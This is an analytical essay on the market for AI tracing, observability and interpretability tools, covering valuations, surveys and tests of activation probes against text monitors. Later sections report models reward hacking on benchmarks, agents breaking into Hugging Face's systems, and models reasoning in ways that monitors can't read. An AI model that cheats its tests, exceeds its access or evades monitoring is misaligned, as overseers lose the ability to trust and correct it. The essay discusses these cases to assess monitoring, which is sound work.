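So many acquisitions probably mean both that customers badly want tracing and that it is becoming a feature of larger products. Customers may expect every monitoring product to include traces of AI agents but refuse to pay much extra for them. In that case, a company selling only traces would struggle, and companies with broader products would have to add them or lose business.

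The purchase price of a tracing company doesn't show how much customers would pay for tracing alone. Suppose a monitoring company earns $2 billion a year and expects to lose 5% of that to competitors that can trace AI agents. Buying a tracing company would save it $100 million a year, so it could reasonably pay $915 million even if it then gave the tracing away to every existing customer. That price would reflect what customers pay for the whole product and how likely they are to leave, and no one outside the company could tell how much of it was for traces.

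ClickHouse has been fairly open that it wanted a feature, and plans to make monitoring of language-model applications "a native part" of its product for building AI systems on company data. It compares the deal with its earlier purchases of an open-source server-monitoring tool and a tool for moving data between databases. It also described the market as split among dozens of suppliers, including older monitoring companies adding AI features. This competition makes it even harder to charge a high price for traces that customers can easily send elsewhere.

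LangChain has stayed independent, but it too has moved beyond tracing. In October 2025 it wrote that LangSmith, which had previously helped developers understand and test their agents, now also ran agents and would let employees build them without writing code. Goldman points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then built in some of the functions that once made LangChain's free tools distinctive, which gave LangChain a strong incentive to sell more than records. Investors who valued LangChain at $3 billion were therefore buying into a platform for building, running and controlling agents, and the valuation doesn't show how much they thought the traces alone were worth.

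### What LangChain's customers pay

The most useful public revenue figure in this market is over a year old. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that LangChain's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was between $12 million and $16 million. ARR is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, for example the latest month's income multiplied by 12. When Goldman asked about the estimate that October, a LangChain spokesperson said it was "low for where we are today" but declined to give another figure, and added that the company was not yet profitable.

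Dividing the October valuation by the July estimate gives a ratio of roughly 78 to 104:

$1,250m ÷ $16m ≈ 78

$1,250m ÷ $12m ≈ 104

The two figures are from different dates, and the ratio would be lower if revenue had grown in between. With an ARR of $25 million in October, for example, it would be 50. The gap may be smaller, though, because Goldman also mentions rumours that investors had completed the round over the summer, which would mean they set the price at about the time of TechCrunch's report.

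Even a ratio of 50 requires a lot of future growth. If LangChain's revenue started at $14 million, the middle of the reported range, and doubled every year for five years, it would reach $448 million. At ten times that revenue, the company would be worth about $4.5 billion, or 3.6 times its October 2025 valuation. Customers' payments in 2025 made such a forecast possible, but most of the forecast revenue had not yet been earned.

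LangChain's later valuation of $3 billion is a poor guide to its later revenue. At the old ratio of 78 to 104 times ARR, it would correspond to an ARR of $29 million to $38 million. At 30 times ARR, it would correspond to $100 million. Both estimates are believable for a company that has grown quickly, but they imply very different levels of demand.

The airline whose refund agent handles 500,000 requests a month would pay $2,645 a month for LangSmith at list prices, or about $31,700 a year. LangChain's reported ARR in mid-2025 equaled the bills of roughly 380 to 500 such airlines. That is enough revenue to show that companies find LangSmith useful, but 500 customers of that size would be few compared with the number of companies that have tried it.

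LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations now use LangSmith, including Toyota, Nvidia and Salesforce, but it hasn't published how many of them pay. Around the time of the February 2024 funding round, Sequoia put the number of companies using LangSmith each month at more than 5,000. If the two counts are comparable, the number of organisations using LangSmith has grown by about 40% while LangChain's valuation has risen fifteenfold. They may well not be, because a monthly count excludes companies that don't use the product every month. Still, the counts suggest that LangChain has grown mainly because each customer uses the product more.

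Similarly, LangChain reported in October 2025 that LangSmith's monthly trace volume had grown twelvefold in a year. LangChain charges for traces, so this is better evidence of demand than a count of sign-ups. Revenue may not have grown as fast, because large customers usually negotiate discounts and a single customer that deploys a busy agent can add millions of traces. But customers would have little reason to keep sending so many traces if they didn't find them useful.

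The most impressive customer result comes from Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments and uses LangSmith to run and govern its agents. LangChain says this cut the time Workday needs to deploy a new agent from five months to less than a day. If two engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, had worked on it full time for those five months, Workday would save about $167,000 per agent, so one deployment would cover several times the airline's annual bill.

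The actual time saved is hard to judge because LangChain hasn't explained what filled the five months. Much of the delay could have been waiting for security approval or building a place for the agents to run, and Workday may have shortened those steps by changing its own procedures at the same time. Workday's venture arm is also an investor in LangChain. Still, the result suggests that Workday values getting agents into service quickly and keeping control of them. Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, described the product's purpose similarly, telling the Wall Street Journal that an agent's behaviour "is the hard part to control".

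LangChain's investors may be helping to pay for all this. The company had 435 full-time employees in November 2026 and planned to have 850 by the end of 2027. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, the current staff cost $87 million a year. LangChain's revenue covers that only if it has grown more than fivefold since mid-2025. Many of these employees are presumably building products that LangChain will sell later, so a shortfall wouldn't prove that LangSmith loses money on each customer. But if investors are subsidizing the price, customers haven't yet shown that they would pay the full cost of the service.

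### What Goodfire might earn

Goodfire has not published a revenue figure. At its prices, it would have to sell about 1,000 to 1,300 Silico subscriptions, or 12 to 16 research projects at $1 million each, to match the $12 million to $16 million in revenue that LangChain reportedly had at a similar valuation. Silico went on sale only after the funding round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, so investors in that round can't have relied on subscription sales.

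Ember, Goodfire's earlier product for steering two Llama models, wasn't set up to earn much. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger model and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used its full allowance all year would have processed about 26 billion tokens and paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 240 to 320 such customers to match LangChain's revenue. Some customers may have negotiated higher limits, but most would have used far less than the standard one.

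According to the same profile, the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month in August 2025, and hundreds of researchers were using it. Six months later Goodfire deprecated the product. The growth may have stopped soon after the profile, or it may never have produced enough revenue to keep Ember going. Goodfire may also have decided that its researchers' time was better spent elsewhere. In any of these cases, token growth was a poor guide to what customers would pay.

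Goodfire is probably better suited to research projects than to selling subscriptions to thousands of customers. In its February 2026 funding announcement, it wrote that it worked "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, and was looking for "a few select design partners". It also wrote that its partners and customers wanted to "design, edit, and debug" models reliably. A customer could want to do any of these without wanting an explanation of the model for its own sake.

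It is often unclear whether Goodfire's partners are paying customers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente, a start-up that uses AI to detect Alzheimer's disease, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire's announcement discusses Prima Mente alongside "partners" such as the Mayo Clinic and the non-profit Arc Institute. Some partners may have contributed a model and data instead of money, in which case their partnerships would not show that interpretability was worth what it cost to provide.

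### Downloads, free users and market forecasts

Companies that don't publish revenue usually publish other figures, such as download counts. LangChain reported 90 million monthly downloads for its two main free tools in October 2025. ClickHouse reported 23.1 million monthly installations of the code that connects applications to Langfuse.

Most of these downloads probably don't come from new users. Software teams test their code on temporary machines, which often download every component again for each test. A team that runs 200 tests a day this way would account for 6,000 downloads a month, and 15,000 of these teams would account for all 90 million. One installation can also count as two downloads, because LangChain rebuilt one of its two tools to run on the other, and a developer who installs the first now gets both.

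The downloads are even weaker evidence of payments because the tools are free. LangChain earns its revenue from LangSmith (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*). A developer can build an agent with the free tools and send its traces to Langfuse, Datadog or nowhere. The free tools do help LangChain find customers, but no one can work out what a million downloads are worth unless the company publishes how many of the tools' users later subscribe.

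Counts of large companies have a similar weakness. In October 2025 LangChain reported that 35% of the Fortune 500, or 175 companies, used its services. In January 2026 ClickHouse reported that 63 used Langfuse. A company can be counted because one engineer tried a free version, and the same company can appear in both counts. Each company also counts once, whether it traces every agent it runs or a single experiment.

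Helicone is the clearest example of how having many users doesn't guarantee much revenue. It announced that more than 16,000 organisations had used it over three years. That is more than twice the number now on LangSmith, though the totals aren't strictly comparable because Helicone's covers its whole history. If that many users had been paying well, Mintlify would have had every reason to keep developing the product. Popularity among developers is also a poor guide to commercial value. In August 2026 Langfuse had about three times as many stars, which programmers use to mark projects they like, on the code-sharing site GitHub as Arize's Phoenix did. Arize nevertheless sold for $915 million, presumably in large part because of its separate paid platform.

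Free use shows that people find a product worth the time it takes to set up, and busy engineering teams have little time to spare. But we can't tell from it how many users would stay if they had to pay, or whether they would instead store the same records in a database they already own.

Market-size forecasts are even less directly tied to what customers decide to buy. Contrary Research places Goodfire in the market for "explainable AI" and gives estimates of about $10 billion for 2025 and $25 billion for 2030, which implies growth of 20% a year. A 1% share of that market in 2025 would have required about $100 million in revenue, more than the $57 million Goodfire had raised from investors since its founding.

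The category is also much broader than Goodfire's products. Contrary includes checking software for fairness and tracing decisions, and a lender can do both for an ordinary credit-scoring formula that contains no language model. Spending on such checks doesn't show whether companies want to know how a language model works. Contrary also suggests that Goodfire could serve drug discovery, for which it cites a forecast of $8 billion to $10 billion by 2030. But a drug company that pays Goodfire to find out what a model has learned about DNA wants to learn about biology, and it may have no interest in explaining a chatbot's behavior.

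## What practitioners say they need in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews give a better idea of why companies buy these tools than sales figures, which seldom show the reason. Two of the better ones cover people who build agents. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey, drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), an academic study and the more independent of the two, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025.

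Neither group of respondents is typical of business as a whole. In LangChain's survey, 63% worked in technology and about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. Pan and colleagues recruited their respondents through a summit and an online course on agents at Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup, and professional networks. Their main results cover only the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results come from about 30 people.

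| | LangChain | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Check outputs with human review | 59.8% of those that evaluate | 74% (23 of 31) |
| Use an LLM judge | 53.3% of those that evaluate | 52% (16 of 31) |
| Most common main difficulty | Quality, about a third | Core technical performance, 38% (11 of 29) |
| Do not fine-tune models | 57% | 14 of 20 teams |
| Run their own or open models | About a third | 3 of 20 teams |

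### What teams have in place

In LangChain's survey, 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among organisations with agents in production, the shares were 94% and 71.5%. The tracing figures are the better measure of demand for traces, since "some form of observability" could mean little more than an alert when a server fails.

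Scoring was less common. About 52% tested their agents on prepared examples and 37% scored live traffic, while 23% of organisations with agents in production did no evaluation. A trace is useful the first time an agent fails, but a team can't score anything until someone decides what a correct answer looks like.

These figures measure use, not purchases. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software instead of adopting a framework such as LangChain's, and teams like that may well build their own trace viewers too. Building software in-house is also getting easier. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,719 people, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools.

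People who don't build agents are far less likely to monitor language models. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, collected more than 1,300 responses online and at industry events from people who work in observability. *AI in observability in 2026* (Grafana Labs, 2026) reports that only 14% of respondents were monitoring language-model applications in production, up from 5% a year earlier.

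Grafana's 14% is compatible with LangChain's 89%. If 94% of Grafana's respondents with such applications in production monitored them, as in LangChain's survey, a total of 14% would mean that only about 15% of respondents had any to monitor. Grafana Labs calls the 14% probably its least reliable statistic, because companies are adopting these applications so quickly. But in an estimate of market size, the 89% applies only to companies that already build agents.

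The two surveys of agent builders also largely agree on what holds builders back. About a third of LangChain's respondents chose quality, which included accuracy, consistency and keeping to company policy, as the main barrier to production. Another 20% chose slow responses. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9%. Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five categories by importance, and the most common first choice was core technical performance, which includes reliability.

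An airline worried about its AI making up refund promises would probably have chosen quality in one survey and core technical performance in the other. Neither answer would show whether the airline would rather fix the problem with traces, better tests or an explanation of the model's computations.

### How teams find and fix faults

Interviews are more useful here because people can bring up needs that a questionnaire doesn't list. Pan and colleagues spoke with each team for 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers independently sorted the notes into themes. The teams wanted above all to know whether their agents' answers were correct, and many had no quick way to find out. Developers of coding agents can compile the code and run its tests, but a team that automated insurance approvals got feedback much later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

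Most teams therefore relied on people. Experts checked answers before anyone acted on them. Several teams also built sets of questions with agreed answers and added to them as users brought new cases. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Typically, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent low-confidence responses to experts along with a random sample of the rest.

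Teams also dealt with unreliable agents by giving them less freedom. Six allowed their agents only to read data. One of these agents investigated outages and proposed repairs, but an engineer had to carry them out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Almost all the teams wrote their prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help, because they wanted methods that were "controllable and interpretable". Here, "interpretable" means that an engineer can read the prompt.

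One problem practitioners described was that newer models sometimes broke agents that had worked well before, because developers had fitted the prompts and tests to the old model's behaviour. Comparing the two models' internals might have shown what had changed, but teams instead kept the old model running alongside the new one.

None of the published findings describes a team asking for a model's activations. Teams could have raised the subject, since the interviewers asked what tools and techniques they used to make sure their systems worked. However, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models and had no access to activations. The other three are more informative. Pan and colleagues explain the use of open models by the cost of heavy workloads and by rules against sharing sensitive data, and don't mention a wish to study the models. Still, three teams are too few to support a firm conclusion.

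Researchers who design debugging tools have also mostly focused on prompts and outputs. According to *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), debugging a language model mainly means writing better prompts, and users often struggle to express what they want or to work out why an output is wrong. The paper adds that little research existed on how developers debug teams of agents.

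*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for agents that write software. Developers can pause the agent at a chosen point, step through its work, and edit a prompt or tool call before it continues. Adding the debugger to three existing agents required editing about 40 lines of code in each. In a study with twelve participants, people interpreted the agents' work better when they used the debugger.

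The tool's own designers ran this small test, but it bears on Leo Gao's hope that interpretability would give developers a proper debugger. Hutter and Pradel built a debugger that doesn't use activations. When an agent takes 50 steps, finding the step that went wrong may be most of the developer's work.

Posts that developers write outside surveys can also show what they need. *When Agents Fail* (2026) examines bugs that developers discussed on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Such posts are not limited to fixed answer options, but they overrepresent faults that a stranger can help to fix. For example, an engineer who suspects that a closed model has learned something odd about refunds has little reason to ask about it on Stack Overflow.

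For people who run computer systems, the clearest unmet need is an alarm for when a model invents an answer. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Of these, 85% said detecting invented answers was important, but only 58% said they could do it reliably. The 58% figure is probably too high, because teams often never learn that they missed an invented answer.

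About half of Splunk's respondents said their observability tools were not built to monitor AI, which may create an opening for new products. However, 38% said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Suppliers of tracing or interpretability tools will find it hard to sell to a company where no team's budget covers the problem.

### What "explainability" means in a questionnaire

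Surveys that mention explainability appear to show much stronger demand for interpretability. In Grafana's survey, 95% of respondents said it was important for AI tools to explain their reasoning. In the company's press release, Grafana Labs vice-president Marc Chipouras called explainability "the price of admission" (Grafana Labs, 2026).

The question's examples of explaining were to "show sources, query logic, or confidence levels". A tool can do all three without anyone examining its activations. For instance, it can show its query logic by displaying the database query it ran. The 95% also includes everyone who answered "somewhat important". And the question was about AI features that help engineers monitor their systems, so the answers don't show what those engineers want to know about the language models in their own products.

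A second Grafana Labs survey on the same subject, *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), offers a more useful comparison. The company and the research firm ETR surveyed 300 IT and engineering decision-makers. Explainability and a proven record of accuracy tied, at 45% each, as the things most likely to increase their trust in AI-generated findings. A buyer who would be satisfied with a good record may not need an explanation.

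Pan and colleagues defined "explainability and interpretability" as "making decisions understandable to humans". A support agent that cites the right fare rule meets that definition. They grouped explainability and interpretability with fairness and liability for an agent's decisions in a category called "transparency and governance", which only 3% ranked first.

That 3% is one respondent out of 29. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 17%. Respondents also had to rank the categories, so a team could care a lot about explanations and still put reliability first. The result is decent evidence that explainability was not most teams' first priority, but it doesn't measure how many would pay for it.

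Analysts use the word even more loosely. Gartner (2026) predicts that explainable AI will help raise the share of generative AI deployments with investment in observability from 15% to 50% by 2028. It says explainable AI shows "why a model responded a certain way". Yet for important applications it recommends "XAI tracing", which documents the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output. An ordinary trace can hold both, so a company could fully follow this advice by buying LangSmith, even though a model's written reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer.

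### Concern and action

*Building AI trust* reports that in a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to mitigate it. Even if everyone working to mitigate the risk also called it a key risk, fewer than half of those who called it a key risk were working to mitigate it.

It is unclear what the 17% were doing. The article describes explainable AI as a way to understand a system's "inner workings", but also discusses observability products and methods called SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input, such as a patient's age or medical history, contributed to a prediction. A bank that used these methods only on a credit-scoring formula could count itself among the 17%.

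McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which covers about 500 organisations, finds that action lags behind concern for nearly every AI risk, not only explainability, with especially large gaps for intellectual property and personal privacy. Almost 60% of respondents called gaps in knowledge and training the main barrier to responsible AI practices. Companies may therefore neglect explainability for the same reasons they neglect privacy, so the 23-point difference is poor evidence that they would buy explainability tools if the right product existed.

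The most common concern in the 2026 survey was inaccuracy, which 74% of respondents called a highly relevant risk. McKinsey doesn't discuss newer figures for explainability in its accounts of that survey or of its broader 2026 survey, so the 40% and 17% are now two years old.

The plans companies report are mostly for tools that record and score what AI systems do. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), 63% of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation within a year. Among regulated companies, 42% planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16% of other companies. Reporting a plan doesn't commit a company to it, but these plans are at least for products that companies can buy and use with closed models.

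### How far to trust the answers

Companies that sell AI tools ran most of these surveys, and each survey tends to find an unmet need for what the company sells. LangChain calls observability "table stakes" for agents. Cleanlab, which sells software for catching unreliable AI answers, reports that visibility is the top investment priority. Monte Carlo (2026), which sells monitoring for data and AI, surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and concluded that companies were deploying agents faster than they were learning to operate them. These findings may all be correct, but a company that promotes a survey to its own followers will hear mainly from people who already care about the subject. LangChain's respondents, for example, often mentioned building agents with the company's own tools.

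Usage data avoids some of the problems with surveys and interviews. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses data from the language-model applications of more than a thousand customers. This data can show which models companies use and how often calls fail. It can't measure interest in interpretability, though, because Datadog's product gives customers no way to send activations.

The questionnaires have a similar gap. Pan and colleagues published all 47 of their questions, and none is about traces or activations. The closest is an answer option called "internal confidence estimation", which covers token probabilities and other measures of a model's uncertainty. LangChain's published results don't mention activations either. Yet about a third of its respondents' organisations were investing in running their own models, which is some 450 respondents if everyone answered that question. They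 could have said whether they had ever wanted to examine a model's internals.

People may also fail to ask for a tool because they have never seen one work. This was recently true of ordinary traces. In Grafana's 2025 survey, 42% of respondents said that monitoring language-model applications was not on their radar, and the share fell to 29% a year later. A survey of the same people in 2023 would have found almost no interest in a product that LangChain was about to sell successfully. If practitioners don't mention interpretability, that is reasonably good evidence that few companies are looking for it today, but weak evidence about what they will want in 2028.

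The surveys of agent builders also describe agents from 2025. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is few enough for human review to be practical. As agents work for longer without supervision, companies will need more automatic checks, which could increase demand for both probes and LLM judges.

### Two questions that would separate the needs

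A better survey would avoid the words "explainability", "transparency" and "understanding" altogether. It would describe what the customer receives, and it would make an explanation cost something. Its first question could be open, so that respondents aren't limited to the products a researcher has thought of:

> Think of the last fault in your language-model application that took more than a day to resolve. Could you see all of the model's inputs and outputs? If so, what else did you need to know before deciding what to do? If nothing, write "nothing".

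Respondents who couldn't see the inputs and outputs needed better records. Those who write "nothing" had enough with a trace. Someone who wanted to know how often the fault occurred needed evaluation. The interesting answers would come from people who write that the model had the right policy in front of it and ignored it. Some of them would be satisfied with a prompt that works, so the second question has to find out whether they would pay for more:

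> Suppose you have none of the services below. Each costs $1,000 a month and works with the model you use now. Your team has $3,000 a month and can spend whatever is left on other engineering work. Which would you buy, if any?
>
> - A searchable record of what went into and came out of the model, and of each step the application took
> - An alert when a reply is probably wrong, without a reason
> - A report on which calculations inside the model produced a reply that you choose, with tests showing how the reply changes when those calculations change
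> - None of these

The three services should appear in a random order for each respondent, because people tend to favour the first option they read. Respondents can buy all three, so someone who needs records first doesn't have to give up the report. The alert is for people who want to catch bad replies and don't care how. Without it, some of them would choose the report as the closest substitute.

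People spend hypothetical money more freely than real money, so the researchers should also vary the price, for example by showing different groups $200, $1,000 or $5,000 and changing the budget to match. With 400 people in each group, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points. If interest in the report falls sharply between $200 and $1,000 while interest in records stays steady, many people are curious about their models but few would pay Silico's current price to learn more.

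The question assumes every service works with the respondent's model, so it leaves out the access barrier that users of closed models face. Researchers should separately count people who run open-weight models, and ask them whether they have ever studied their models' activations and, if so, what they did with the results.

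## Tests of internal signals against reading a model's outputs

Operators in Splunk's survey wanted an alarm that catches invented answers, and companies already pay for alarms that read a model's text. A seller of internal detection therefore has to show buyers, who needn't care how models work, that probes reading a model's activations catch more bad cases than a second model reading the same conversation, or catch them for less money. In tests published in 2026, probes were much cheaper, but the accuracy results were mixed.

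### Probes for cheating

In September 2026, Goodfire published a study of reward hacking, a problem that mainly worries model developers. Goodfire gave three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) the tasks in three common agent benchmarks and found cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Those rates depend on a broad definition of cheating. Goodfire's examples include models that reason about hidden tests and models that copy a solution from memory after being told to work it out themselves. A developer who worries only about agents tampering with the grader would count fewer cases.

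The researchers calculated the probe, a difference-in-means direction, from simple, artificial examples of code. To see what it had captured, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of being fast. Another described an image-translation system that hid information in its pictures for later use. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the probe probably responds to gaming a measure in general. That is good evidence of what the direction represents, but it doesn't show how many cheats the probe catches.

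Goodfire says its probes catch cheating that language models miss when they monitor the written reasoning. This could be true even if the language models caught more cheating overall, since each monitor can find cases the other misses. To choose between them, a buyer needs to know what share of cheating each one catches at the same false alarm rate.

The study suggests that a developer could pause a training run when cheating starts, or find tasks that are impossible to solve honestly and repair them before training continues. For either purpose, the developer needs to know which attempts involved cheating, but not how the model came to cheat.

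### What a flag is worth

In October 2026, Goodfire offered monitors for malicious use through Baseten, a company that hosts models for its customers. Goodfire reports that the monitors catch 93% of malicious sessions and wrongly flag 5.5% of harmless ones. Checking a million exchanges costs about $185, compared with $5,420 and $200,000 for two alternatives in which a language model reads the text.

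The arrangement with Baseten solves the access problem for companies that rent open-weight models, because the host can run the probe on its own machines, where the activations are. Users of closed models still have to wait for their provider to offer something similar.

The difference in total price is largest for anyone with a huge archive to check. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each were as short as one exchange, screening them all would cost about $89,000 at the probe's price, and $2.6 million or $96 million at the other two prices. Real agent transcripts are far longer, so all three figures would be higher.

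As with an LLM judge, most of the monitor's flags would be wrong if malicious sessions were rare. If 1,000 of a million sessions were malicious, the monitor would catch 930 of them, but it would also flag 54,945 harmless sessions (5.5% of 999,000). Only about 1.7% of its 55,875 flags would be correct.

The table applies the same two error rates to different jobs. Goodfire measured them only for malicious sessions, so the other rows are illustrations.

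| Job | Real cases per million | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions, 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| Wrong refund replies, 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 14.6% |
| Cheating in training, 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94.4% |

A developer whose model cheats half the time could act on the probe's flags directly. A company looking for rare attackers would need a second check, because acting on the flags alone would interrupt 59 innocent customers for every attacker.

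People can't do that check alone. At five minutes per session, 55,875 flags would take 4,656 hours, or about 29 people working full time for a month. The obvious second check is one of the language models that the probe was supposed to replace, reading only the flagged sessions. If each session is a single exchange, the costs per million are:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Probe alone | $185 |
| Cheaper text reader on everything | $5,420 |
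| Probe, then cheaper text reader on flags | $488 |
| Dearer text reader on everything | $200,000 |
| Probe, then dearer text reader on flags | $11,360 |

The second check accounts for most of the bill in both combinations, but the buyer still saves over 90%. If the text reader catches 90% of the malicious sessions it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 837 malicious sessions and about 2,750 harmless ones. Of these flags, 23% would be correct, and people could review them all in about 300 hours. The combination would catch 84% of malicious sessions, which is less than either method catches alone. The results could also be worse, because the text reader may well flag the same harmless conversations as the probe, such as a security engineer testing her own company's network.

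Small companies would save much less. An airline with 500,000 exchanges a month would save at most $2,600 a month by replacing the cheaper text reader with a probe. A host that handles a billion exchanges would save over $5 million. This suggests that hosts and model developers are the likely buyers of internal detection, and that application developers would get it as a feature of another service they rent.

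### Results from other laboratories

Goodfire sells the monitors whose accuracy it reports, so results from other companies matter a lot. The most favourable come from Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated a probe to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless conversations. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text.

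That result is unusual, and the researchers acknowledge that probes used alone generally perform worse than language models. Their probe is more capable than the simple ones described earlier. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, which is still tiny, and it keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a request to scan a network can score differently depending on what the user said before. The researchers also labelled each request, action and explanation separately instead of the conversation as a whole, so the probe could learn that a refusal is harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

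An LLM judge supplied all the labels, more than a million of them. It worked through a fixed set of policy questions for each passage and left the passage unlabelled if it couldn't reach a clear answer. Unlabelled passages don't count towards the score, so the test leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a monitor in use would have to decide. Because the labels came from the judge, the probe is partly a cheaper, faster imitation of it. A small text classifier trained on the same labels would also be cheap to run, so a buyer should ask how the probe compares with one.

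Running the probe on its own graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The extra processor would add an eighth to the hardware of a company that serves its model from eight processors, but a trivial amount for a company with hundreds. The probe also works only on Beam. A company that switches models can keep the labelled conversations, but has to run them through the new model and train another probe.

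Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro reading the same prompts, and more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

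The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, because averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 5 per token, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, which would raise a flag. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.97, and the probe would miss the passage. Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, but a single odd token can then raise a false alarm. One of the team's designs averages the scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts would also help, but the researchers found it more than ten times as expensive.

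This matters to anyone buying a probe for agents, because an agent's inputs can include whole documents and long histories. A probe's good results on short questions are weak evidence of how well it will work in a session that runs for hours.

The DeepMind team got its best results by combining the two methods. Prompts with a very low probe score pass, those with a very high score are flagged, and Gemini reads only the rest. With Gemini reading 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. Another setting did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This design also avoids some of the losses in the earlier example, where the text reader could overrule the probe even when it gave a near-certain score.

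Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini. It could have had a language model read everything instead. Its choice is better evidence of the value of internal detection than a seller's test, because Google would have paid the real cost of either method. However, Google built the probes itself rather than buying them from a vendor.

OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Goodfire's Dan Balsam had said that OpenAI might be an exception to the laboratories' use of probes, but by the end of October it was using them at least on its own agents.

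More elaborate internal tools have done worse. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary probes on the activations generalised better to new kinds of prompt than classifiers that used autoencoder features. The autoencoder discards part of the activations when it rebuilds them, so a classifier that uses only its features has less information. A probe uses the full activations, but it produces a score without a list of concepts. Probes have so far been the better product for companies that want automatic alerts.

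### When the text is enough

A text monitor would have been enough to catch some failures if it had been running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitor it now uses to read models' written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

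The later investigation also relied on text. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. According to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report.

He doesn't conclude that the internals were unimportant. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could compare the agents' explanations with what the model had computed. He also cites Nanda, Smith and colleagues, who wrote that most interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as agents working through long chains of reasoning in complicated environments. The incident is therefore consistent with both limited access and immature methods. Still, the 91-page report on the most closely studied AI failure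 of the year contained no explanation of what the model had computed, which is awkward for anyone selling such explanations.

Internal signals should be most useful on tasks where a model computes its answer before the answer appears in its text. In a study of models' written reasoning, Goodfire used probes to predict a model's final answer before the model had finished writing. On easier factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, the probes could often do this from the start, while a language model reading the reasoning caught up later. On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, both started with low accuracy and improved together, and the model seems to have been working out the answer as it wrote.

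The researchers could also get the model's early answers to easy questions by interrupting it and making it choose immediately, which doesn't require activations. The probe's design mattered a great deal. Linear probes that read a single token were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The text that models write may become less informative as they improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, probes will become more valuable relative to monitors that read text, even if the probes themselves don't improve.

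That trend matters less to an airline. If its agent invents a refund rule, the rule appears in the reply, and a language model can check it against the current fare policy. A probe might cost less to run, but it would need its own training examples and wouldn't reflect later changes to the policy. The case for internal detection is much stronger when the harm doesn't appear in any single output, such as when a coding agent's solution passes every test because the agent had memorized the answers.

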